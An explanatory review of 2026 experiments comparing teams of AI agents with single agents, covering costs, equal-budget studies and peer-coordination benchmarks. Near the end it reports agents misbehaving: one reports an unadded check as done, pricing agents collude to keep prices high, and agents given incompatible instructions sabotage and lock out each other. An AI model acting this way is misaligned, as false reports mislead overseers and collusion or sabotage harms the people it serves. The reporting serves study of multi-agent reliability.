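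The century is a poor estimate of how long one agent would need, because it assumes the agent would have to write everything the team wrote. The paper is about 165 pages long. At 1,000 tokens a page, it contains about one token for every 800,000 the agents produced, whereas the finished Fermat proof was about 4% of the August team's output. Nearly all of the Navier–Stokes output must have been exploration, checking and messages. A single agent might have needed far fewer tokens because it would not have repeated other agents' failed attempts, but it might also have pursued a wrong approach for years.

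### Messages and money

The agents sent one message for every 48,000 output tokens. If the successful group sent them all, each agent sent about 270, or one every 20 minutes. If every message had gone to every agent, each would have received more than eight a second for 88 hours. That is far more than an agent could use, so most messages must have reached only a small part of the group. Every agent that receives a message has to read it, and OpenAI does not describe how it routed the messages, so it is unclear how much computation they took in total.

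On the other problems, the agents used about 170 billion output tokens and sent 2.2 million messages, or one for every 77,000 tokens. The Navier–Stokes agents sent messages more often, perhaps because their group was larger or they had more progress to share.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated several million, according to Quanta Magazine. Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same price, the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. These calculations leave out the cost of the text the agents read, and the internal model may cost more or less to run than Astra.

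Cost per solved task should also include failed attempts. If the agents solved only Navier–Stokes and Euler, their output cost $7.5 million per solved problem at Astra's prices.

### Whether the proof needed 10,000 agents

It is hard to tell how much the teamwork contributed, because OpenAI has not published a run in which one agent, or thousands of agents working separately, attempted the same problem with the same model. The model was also new, and OpenAI calls it "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. Perhaps any large number of attempts with it would have found the proof. The model also improved during the run, which makes the team's contribution even harder to isolate.

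The successful group used the Euler solution and findings from other groups, so sharing information probably helped. But OpenAI could have put the same information in the prompts of 10,000 agents that never exchanged a message. Comparing such a run with the actual one would show what the messages added.

The Euler result is a reason to doubt that the group had to be so large. Nearly 100 agents worked on Euler for 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with 880,000 for Navier–Stokes if that group was at full size throughout. At 41 tokens per second, the Euler agents would have written about 740 million tokens, costing $37,000 at Astra's prices. Navier–Stokes is harder because viscosity tends to smooth out the flow, so 100 agents might have failed. But OpenAI enlarged the group by moving agents it already had running, and it has not reported testing how many the problem needed.

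Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had meanwhile been working on closely related problems in a very different way, using models from several companies. By August 22, after most of a year of slow progress, they had a Lean-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. A rumor about their work prompted OpenAI's effort. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out. If it did happen, some of the team's success came from what the model had already learned about the problem.

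### Sixty subagents and the zeta function

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a result on the Riemann hypothesis that took far less computation. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how prime numbers are distributed, and states that all the relevant zeros lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and an unreleased version of Claude raised this to 67.2%. The model used 31 million output tokens in two sessions, about one four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total. A single agent writing 41 tokens per second could produce that many in about nine days.

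The user was Jarred Sumner, who had led the translation of Bun and is not a mathematician. He asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, an account that Claude wrote from its logs, says this session used about a thousand short-lived agents. Nothing in the final argument came from them, but they left a list of 106 ideas that had survived an initial test. In the next session, a coordinating agent judged that none of the 106 was a partial proof, and used the list only to tell subagents what not to repeat.

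The coordinator launched 60 subagents over 54 hours, but Sumner's interruption stopped two of them before they could run. Each subagent received a written brief and a list of files to read, and could not see the other agents. Two subagents supplied the core ideas, and 13 checked other agents' work. Another 30 worked on attempts that failed or did not end up in the final argument.

The successful ideas came one after another. One subagent found that a quantity that needed to be positive was often negative, which was an obstacle to proving the full hypothesis. The coordinator did nothing with this for twelve hours. When Sumner asked for more ideas, it identified the negative part as something that might limit the number of zeros off the line, and it briefed a new subagent to try this. The subagent found that the method could not work, but a reversed version could count zeros on the line. Three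 and a half hours after it started, the subagent had an argument that at least half of the zeros were on the line.

The coordinator told Sumner "my prior is that it's wrong" and sent the argument to three referees, which could not read each other's reports. They found a gap in the write-up, and one proposed a repair that another agent later made rigorous. Sumner then asked Claude to improve the result to two thirds. Another subagent did this using an inequality that its brief had not suggested. Refining the method further raised the figure to 67.2%.

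More agents could have tried more directions at each step, but they could not have shortened the thinking within a step. The subagent that reached two thirds spent about an hour and a half thinking before it began experiments. If it spent all that time generating text, doubling its writing speed would have saved about 45 minutes. The twelve-hour wait delayed the critical path much more, and faster writing would not have helped the coordinator see sooner how the obstacle could be used.

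There was no single-agent control here either, and improving a bound is much easier than solving a prize problem, so the small token count is not proof that OpenAI's run was wasteful. But the logs are better evidence about coordination than OpenAI's totals, because they record which findings later agents used. The core subagent that reached two thirds built on the other core subagent's argument, although the two never exchanged a message. In a best-of-N run, one agent would have had to find every step itself.

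### Other AI proofs of 2026

Some of the year's other results came from one mathematician working with a model. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a function can be reversed. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade, and said each cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without solving, so the cost per solved problem could be much higher.

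On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he steered the search himself, starting with an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Alpöge gave much more mathematical direction than Sumner had in August. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

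Grey Enlightenment points out in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power the Riemann proof took. But we can estimate it from the length of the proof he released, which is 17 million lines of Lean. The two Fermat teams used about 460 and 1,050 output tokens per finished line. At those rates, the Riemann proof would have taken between 8 and 18 billion tokens, which one agent writing 50 tokens per second would need at least five years to produce. Even if one person and one agent found the argument, a large team of agents probably wrote the formal proof.

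## Single agents and teams compared at equal budgets

Almost none of the large projects of 2026 compared the team with a single agent given the same task and budget. Researchers have made that comparison mostly on small tasks. The largest such study, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, first appeared in December 2025 and was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they conclude that a single agent's score is the most reliable guide to whether a team will help.

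### 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues first ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team (separate runs, a lead with subagents, peers, and a hybrid). This made 180 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one benchmark. Two more benchmarks brought the total to 260. Teams had three agents, plus a lead where the arrangement called for one. Every configuration used the same tools and task instructions and, they report, the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt on average.

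| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (lead) | +57% (separate runs) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (separate runs) |
| Workbench | office tasks such as email | 62.9% | +5.7% (peers) | −11% (separate runs) |
| PlanCraft | crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.0% (hybrid) | −70.0% (separate runs) |
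| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (separate runs) |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% (separate runs) | −19% (lead) |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. A lead with subagents raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, while separate runs lowered success on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. The last two rows average nine models' published scores on only 20 tasks per benchmark, so small differences in those rows mean little.

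Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs and a third compares it with competitors, and the lead agent combines their findings. In PlanCraft, every action changes the inventory that the next action depends on, so the work has to be done in order. Kim and colleagues argue that when a team does this work, messages between agents use up tokens that a single agent would have used to track the inventory.

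A task's difficulty or length is a much weaker predictor of whether a team will help. On the study's complexity scale, which runs from 0 to 1, financial analysis scores 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams stop helping at about 0.40, which would put financial analysis, their own best case for teams, just above that threshold.

### Overhead, repeated work and errors

Kim and colleagues also measured how each arrangement worked. The table gives the figures from the latest version of the preprint.

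| Arrangement | Success rate | Turns | Redundancy | Error amplification | Success per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | – | 1.0 | 67.7 |
| Separate runs | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0.48 | 17.2 | 42.4 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.50 | 7.8 | 23.9 |
| Lead with subagents | 46.3% | 27.7 | 0.41 | 4.4 | 21.5 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 0.46 | 5.1 | 13.6 |

A turn is one exchange of reasoning and response, and overhead is the number of extra turns as a percentage of the turns one agent takes. Peers took 26.1 turns where one agent took 7.2, an overhead of 263%.

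Redundancy measures how similar the agents' outputs are in meaning, from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Some redundancy lets agents confirm each other's findings. Above 0.50, more redundancy was associated with slightly less success, presumably because the agents were repeating work.

Error amplification is the figure easiest to misread. In separate runs, nobody reviews an agent's work before the merge, so its mistakes pass into the result. In lead teams, the lead reads its subagents' reports and can catch errors. For example, agents overlooked facts they had already established at a rate of 8.3% in lead teams and 24.1% in separate runs.

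But 17.2 and 4.4 are poor estimates of how often a team's answer will be wrong. Separate runs failed 1.2 times as often as single agents, and the ratio for lead teams was 1.0. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. An earlier version of the preprint defined error amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities, which cannot produce 17.2. The latest version describes it as a trace-level measure, calculated from the text agents produce while working, and defines a different measure for whole tasks. Checking does seem to help, but the gap is also much smaller in the study's count of factual errors, where separate runs made 4.6% more than a single agent and the other teams made 22.7% fewer on average.

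### Whether the budgets were equal

The success rates and the success per 1,000 tokens are hard to reconcile with equal budgets. Single agents and lead teams succeeded almost equally often. If they had also used equally many tokens, their success per 1,000 tokens would be almost the same, but the single agent's is 3.1 times as high. By the same reasoning, hybrid teams used nearly five times as many tokens as one agent. (Only the ratios are meaningful here, because an agent that spends thousands of tokens on one attempt cannot succeed 67.7 times per thousand.)

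The limits on steps also differed. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the maximum total number of steps, but their appendix limits a single agent to 10 steps. Three peers could take 27 in total (three each per round, for three rounds), and three subagents under a lead could take 45 over five rounds.

If teams did more work, their losses on PlanCraft are even stronger evidence against using them there, but it is less certain that teamwork produced the 80.8% gain on financial analysis. Those questions typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes, and a single agent limited to 10 steps may have run out of steps before finishing. Some of the gain could come from the teams' extra steps, as some of the gain in Anthropic's research system probably came from extra tokens.

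The budgets were also tiny. Kim and colleagues warn that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too few tokens left for reasoning. Four agents sharing 4,800 tokens have 1,200 each, while each of the 1,000 agents in the November proof of Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about 2 million. The warning applies when a fixed budget is split among more agents, but the large projects gave their teams more tokens as the teams grew.

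### Larger and mixed teams

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two of the Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams of peers scored best with fewer agents, and teams with a lead agent gained little beyond five.

They also mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. A team with GPT-5 as the lead and the much weaker GPT-5 nano as subagents scored 19%. With the roles reversed, the team scored 21%. A team with GPT-5 in every role scored 34%. Claude and Gemini teams also each scored 5 points higher with the strong model in the subagents than in the lead.

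Cursor's swarm did well with cheap workers, but the workers were capable models with explicit instructions and a compiler to check their code. A subagent searching the web has to judge for itself whether a page answers the question, so using a weak model there may hurt the results more.

### Where the 45% comes from

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's score from the model's ability, the task, the number of agents and the measures of coordination. In the version with 180 configurations, two of its terms determine where extra agents stop helping. If P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, the predicted benefit of a larger team is proportional to

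0.063 − 0.408·P

This is zero at P = 0.063 / 0.408 ≈ 0.154. Adding agents raises the predicted score below that point and lowers it above. Kim and colleagues convert 0.154 to a success rate of about 45%. But 0.154 is above the average single-agent score, which was 46.6%, so it should convert to somewhat more than 46.6%, and 45% is best read as a round number.

The statistical support for the threshold weakened in the latest version. Results from the same benchmark are not independent, so 260 experiments on six benchmarks provide much less information than 260 independent experiments would. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the single agent's score remained a significant predictor (p = 0.004), which they treat as confirming the threshold. But that result mainly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The threshold depends on the interaction between the single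 agent's score and the number of agents, and the p-value for that interaction rose from 0.004 to 0.105.

A better argument for the threshold is that it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The published scores give the same percentage if teams count as helping whenever the best of the four beats the single agent. The best team did so in all nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%, but in only one of the nine where it scored 45% or more. In that case, GPT-5 peers fixed 70% of the bugs and GPT-5 alone fixed 65%.

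Taking the best of four team scores favors the teams. If teams and single agents were equally good, the best of four teams would still win about four times in five, ignoring ties, and nine wins out of nine is only a little better than that. The average of the four teams beat the single agent in just six of the nine low-scoring cases. Chance also favors the rule in another way, since an agent that is unlucky on 20 tasks gets a low score and makes its teams look helpful. The evidence that teams rarely help a strong single agent is much better than the evidence that they usually help a weak one, because one win in nine is far below what equally good teams would achieve.

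The threshold is less reliable than the general pattern. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone, just above the threshold, but 79% with a lead agent and subagents. Single agents score well on PlanCraft, and its steps must be done in order, so either fact could explain the large losses there.

### From 180 configurations to 260

The fitted equation explained 51% of the variance in held-out scores in an early version, 52% in another and 37% in the latest. Replacing the general measure of model ability with one based on agent tasks raises the latest figure to 41%. Yet in every version the equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations.

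These figures are compatible because choosing an arrangement requires only ranking the options correctly. Suppose the equation predicts 30% for one agent and 40% for a lead team, and the true scores are 50% and 60%. Both predictions are 20 points too low, but the equation still picks the better arrangement. Random choice would be right 20% of the time, and an equation that used only the models' abilities was right 54% of the time.

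The held-out configurations came from benchmarks already used to fit the equation. A stricter test would compare the equation with a rule that always picks the arrangement that usually wins on a given benchmark. In the latest version, overhead, redundancy and error amplification also each have one fixed value per arrangement, whatever the task. They add little information beyond which arrangement was used, except through the way they combine with other terms.

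The equation did not predict the best arrangement for newer models. Kim and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid arrangement would do best for all three, with a score of 56%. The hybrids scored between 39% and 44%, and the best team for each model either had a lead or was made up of peers.

The first versions reported strong evidence that teams suffer most on tasks with many tools, but that effect is no longer significant after the correction for shared benchmarks. Kim and colleagues also changed their summary of the results. In a January 2026 post for Google, they wrote that smarter models accelerate the need for teams, as long as the arrangement is right. The journal title, however, says that capable models can outgrow teams, and the abstract calls the threshold a "practical selection rule rather than a universal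 scaling principle".

### Newer models and the threshold

On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The two models that scored lower alone gained more, as the threshold would suggest, although all three results come from one benchmark.

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on the programming benchmark Vibe Code Bench, each at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Team and single-agent scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons, Sol at medium effort. Vals AI concludes that giving one agent more reasoning effort is an alternative worth considering. The extra money would then go toward one agent's history instead of several agents' histories.

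A stronger model exceeds 45% on more tasks, so under the threshold, fewer tasks in any fixed set would call for a team. But users also give stronger models harder work, and a single agent may again fail at most of it. The threshold came from 2025 models, small teams and short tasks, so there is no good reason to expect it to stay at exactly 45%. The more durable advice is to measure a single agent first, and to be skeptical of a team if the agent already does well or if the steps must be done in order.

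### Equal thinking tokens at Stanford

Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled the budget more explicitly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by limiting thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. The questions were multi-hop, meaning the answer depends on several linked facts. Such a question might ask for the birthplace of the director of a film that won a certain prize. The agents had no tools.

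Tran and Kiela begin with a theoretical argument for single agents. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team write on the basis of C. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Writing a message can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. Whatever method a team uses to get from messages to an answer, a single agent could write the same messages itself and apply the same method. The best possible single agent therefore makes no more errors than the best possible team.

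The theorem assumes that the agent makes perfect use of everything in its context, which real models do not. It also assumes that the team's messages contain nothing beyond C. A subagent that searches the web brings back facts from pages the lead has never seen, so the argument applies better to closed questions than to research.

Tran and Kiela tested four models: Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used two sets of questions, FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue, and compared one agent with five kinds of team:

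- In the sequence, a planner lists the steps and each worker passes its result to the next.
- In parallel subtasks, workers solve different parts of the question at the same time.
- In parallel roles, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the whole question.
- In a debate, two agents answer separately and then criticize each other.
- In an ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

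A team had to divide the same limit among its agents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequence | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
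| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average score. Its lead was largest at 1,000 tokens, where it scored 3 points above debate and almost 4 above the sequence. These differences are modest. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-agent score rose by 2.7 points when Tran and Kiela had a model reword the MuSiQue questions without changing their meaning.

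Agents could stop before reaching the limit. With a limit of 1,000, single Gemini 2.5 Flash agents wrote about 260 thinking tokens on average on MuSiQue, while sequences of agents wrote about 530. The single agents did better with about half as many tokens, though Tran and Kiela caution that Google's interface reports thinking tokens only approximately.

In the same run, the single agent and the sequence were both right on 265 of 1,175 questions, only the single agent on 124, and only the sequence on 72. The sequence considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent missed, but it also drifted from the question more often. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the sequence's reasoning but not in its final answer. Always picking the right answer when either had it would score 39.2%, compared with 33.1% for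 the single agent. Best-of-N scoring counts this kind of gain, but a user benefits only with a reliable way to recognize the right answer, such as Lean for proofs.

### When the teams caught up

With a limit of 100 tokens, most teams beat the single agent. Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither side could reason usefully in so little text. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the gap nearly closed for three kinds of team. Single agents stopped improving by about 2,000 tokens, while ensembles kept improving because each member had been short of tokens at lower limits.

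Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, benefited most from working in teams. On MuSiQue with a limit of 5,000, it scored 47.0% in debate and 41.9% alone. The single agent's score rose to 45.5% when it was asked to consider different interpretations before answering, so much of debate's advantage may have come from getting the model to think longer. Even so, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that capable models no longer benefit from collaboration.

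Teams also caught up when the text was damaged. Tran and Kiela ran Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 and corrupted part of the input. The single agent was still ahead when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced by random words. At 70%, the sequence of agents did better, most clearly with random words. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not give the team a clear lead. Dividing the work seems to help most when an agent has trouble telling good information from bad, which could also happen to a long-running agent whose history is full of failed attempts.

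*Do More Agents Help?* (Tao Lin, 2026) is another controlled test, with weaker agents and a broader set of tasks. It ran GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use. Only one of six team designs scored higher than the single agent on average, by a margin that could be chance, and the other five trailed by 2.6 to 11.3 points. The single agent and the teams had the same tools, answer format and method of counting usage, but no fixed token budget. The five trailing teams also cost more than the single agent, so equal budgets would probably not have helped them catch up.

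Unlike the equal-budget tests in the s³ project, these experiments did not train the agents to work together. They compare a model with a lot of practice at working alone to copies of it with little or no practice at working in a team.

### Equal tokens and equal time

A team of agents working in parallel can finish sooner than a single agent that uses the same number of tokens. If four agents write 500 tokens each at 50 tokens per second per agent, they finish in 10 seconds, while one agent needs 40 seconds to write all 2,000. A test that gives both sides 2,000 tokens gives the team no credit for finishing earlier, so it cannot show the main reason developers build teams.

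Tran and Kiela's table allows a rough comparison at equal time. In the parallel-roles team, four agents each get a quarter of the team's token limit, so the team is comparable to a single agent with about a quarter as many tokens. The team scores 39.8% with 2,000 tokens, and one agent scores 39.0% with 500. With 10,000 tokens, the team scores 42.3%, and one agent scores 42.1% with 2,000. The single agent's apparent advantage disappears, but the team uses four or five times as many tokens for almost the same score. This comparison ignores the time needed to combine the answers, and agents often stopped before their limits.

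On these questions, a single agent could save most of the time by stopping early, since going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 raised its score by less than a point. Parallel work is more useful on tasks that need the extra tokens, such as searching hundreds of companies or proving thousands of lemmas. Equal-budget studies have mostly avoided such tasks because they are expensive to repeat.

Teams do not always finish sooner either. In Kim and colleagues' study, one agent took 7.2 turns, while three peers took 26.1 in total, or 8.7 each if they shared the turns equally. If every turn took the same time, the peers would have finished later even working in parallel. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* found that, in a simulated Mars rover test, a team with separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning took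 substantially longer than one agent and used more tokens, with no measurable gain in decision quality. In a study of programming teams published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, Mieczkowski and colleagues did measure a speedup, but only when they assigned the jobs in advance.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and suggest designs that use more computation to give an answer sooner, in which agents pursue several branches at once and the system discards the worse ones. A fair test of such a design would set a fixed standard of quality and report how much time and total computation the team and the single agent each needed to reach it. The Kimi Team's WideSearch comparison came close, but it did not report how much computation the swarm and the single agent had each used to reach a given score.

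## Agents that fail as teammates: experiments with peers

The equal-budget studies measured how often teams succeed. Other researchers have studied what goes wrong between the agents, mostly by having them work as equals on something they share.

Kimi's lead agent uses its subagents like tools, sending each a request and getting back one response. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) contrasts this with the harder case of dealing with a peer, which has its own goals and history, takes no orders and keeps working after it replies. An agent using a tool needs to know only what it asked for and what came back, but an agent dealing with a peer also needs to know what the peer is doing now, and that knowledge goes out of date as both of them work.

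### Two features in one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested peers on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task is to add two small features to the same program. The features are compatible, since the researchers wrote joint solutions that pass all the tests, but in 77% of tasks the features' separate reference solutions conflict.

Two agents each get one feature to add and their own copy of the code. Neither can see the other's feature or files, but they can message each other at any time. A script then merges their changes and repairs trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

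GPT-5 completed 315 tasks alone and 183 in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone and 168 in pairs, and MiniMax-M2 completed 236 alone and 91 in pairs. The comparison puts pairs at a disadvantage, because a single agent can test both features together before it finishes, while neither member of a pair ever sees the combined program. Human programmers would probably also struggle if they could not look at each other's code until the end.

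On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some of this fall is expected, because more features had to pass. At the same success rate per feature, 68.6% for two features would become 57% for three and 47% for four, well above the actual scores. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning in simulated physical environments and includes newer models, found a much smaller decline, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

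### Why the pairs failed

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but messaging had no significant effect on success. When GPT-5 pairs could send messages, a plain Git merge of their work passed the tests in 20.4% of tasks, compared with 13.9% when they could not. After the automatic conflict repairs, both figures were 27.9%. The messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but software could repair most of those conflicts. The messages did not help the agents agree on what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines of a file correctly but never discussed which parameter values their features should use.

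Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the main cause of each:

- In 42%, an agent had a wrong belief about its partner's work, even though the partner had described it clearly. One agent heard exactly where its partner would insert some code and then worked as if that code would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it as done, but the check was missing from the merged program.
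- In 26%, communication broke down. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

These percentages represent 21, 16 and 13 runs, so the order of the causes is uncertain. The categories can also overlap. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent warning its partner that adding a certain section would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and then added it.

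Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. Models learn to distrust claims they cannot check, which is sensible when a user might be misleading them. But an agent working on a separate copy of the code cannot check what its partner has done, so it has to rely on the partner's word. The researchers suggest giving agents something to check, such as pasted code or a test that both features must pass.

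### Newer models on the same tasks

CooperBench (2026) reran its benchmark in May 2026 with GPT-5.5 and let the peers share code through Git. It also tested a pair in which one agent led and both shared a task list and a folder for notes.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two peers with shared Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Lead and member | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

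The gap between one agent and two peers shrank from 20 points with GPT-5 to about 5 with a better model, though the peers' access to each other's code may explain this as much as the model does. The peers finished only 24 seconds sooner than the single agent, while a perfect split would have halved the time. The true saving is probably even smaller, because the single agent ran on busier machines.

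The pair with a lead solved the most tasks but took longer than one agent. The member typically finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the lead then spent about as long merging the two features and rerunning the tests. The peers had nobody to do this. If their changes conflicted, the grader used only the first agent's code, which lacked the second feature. In a third of pairs, the two agents submitted identical code, which CooperBench attributes to agents copying each other's changes until one feature was lost.

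CooperBench's June follow-up, *CooperAgents* (2026), compared parallel work with a hand-off, in which the second agent starts from the first one's finished code. In 7 of 28 pairs, parallel work broke a feature that a single agent had got right. The hand-off never did, but it loses the time that parallel work is supposed to save. On one set of 14 pairs, the second agent often broke the first one's feature in other ways. When the first agent left a test that the second had to keep passing, successes rose from 5 to 8. On another set without this problem, they fell from 9 to 8.

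Newer models do not always work as well in pairs as they do alone. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, which suggests that earlier scores were too low for both single agents and pairs. On 47 valid tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 26 times alone and 13 times as two peers. With Relic, a system that turns lessons from past problems into rules and enforces them, the peers succeeded 28 times. The difference between 26 and 28 could easily be chance, but the improvement from 13 to 28 is large.

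Enforcement seems to matter because agents do not reliably follow rules they have only read. In another experiment by Du and colleagues, new agents passed 25.4% of test cases without inherited rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced them.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) shows that the quality of each agent's own work can be a poor predictor of the combined result. It used Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 pairs of tasks chosen because their requirements were in tension. In one parallel setup, each agent's code passed its own tests 98% of the time, but the merged code passed only 38% of the time. Another setup reached 98% with the same tests, so a joint solution was usually possible.

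### Groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's August experiments used larger groups. In the most successful one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, each assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's findings lay outside the directories assigned to the separate agents. Within those directories, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. The task also suited a group, because an agent that misses a flaw does not hinder the others' searches.

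Anthropic then had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game whose parts depend on each other. It measured coordination by the share of pull requests (proposed changes) that the agents merged into the main program, and by code sharing, which is high when agents work on files written largely by others.

| Models | Changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | few, especially in large groups | agents edited the same files but often conflicted |
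| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | most | very low |
| Sonnet 5 | most | relatively high |

In groups of 80, the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, so only Sonnet 5 clearly got better at working together. Merged changes measure coordination rather than quality, and even Sonnet 5's games were bad. Telling the agents that one of them was the chief executive made little difference. The lead agent in the CooperBench rerun may have helped because it came with shared tools. In a 50-task test there, removing the shared notes cut successes from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46.

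Another experiment tested whether agents pool what they know. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four favored the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts, and the agents' private facts combined favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent given all the facts nearly always chose correctly.

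Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, and extra agents add less when they all try the same thing. In one early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch of the code. A group can also look very busy while getting almost nothing done. In another experiment, agents competing for a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117.

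Agents with separate interests failed in other ways. In a pricing game, agents that were supposed to compete colluded to keep prices up. When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions for the same program, the agents sabotaged each other's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Some Mythos agents still locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so the more capable models did not simply behave better.

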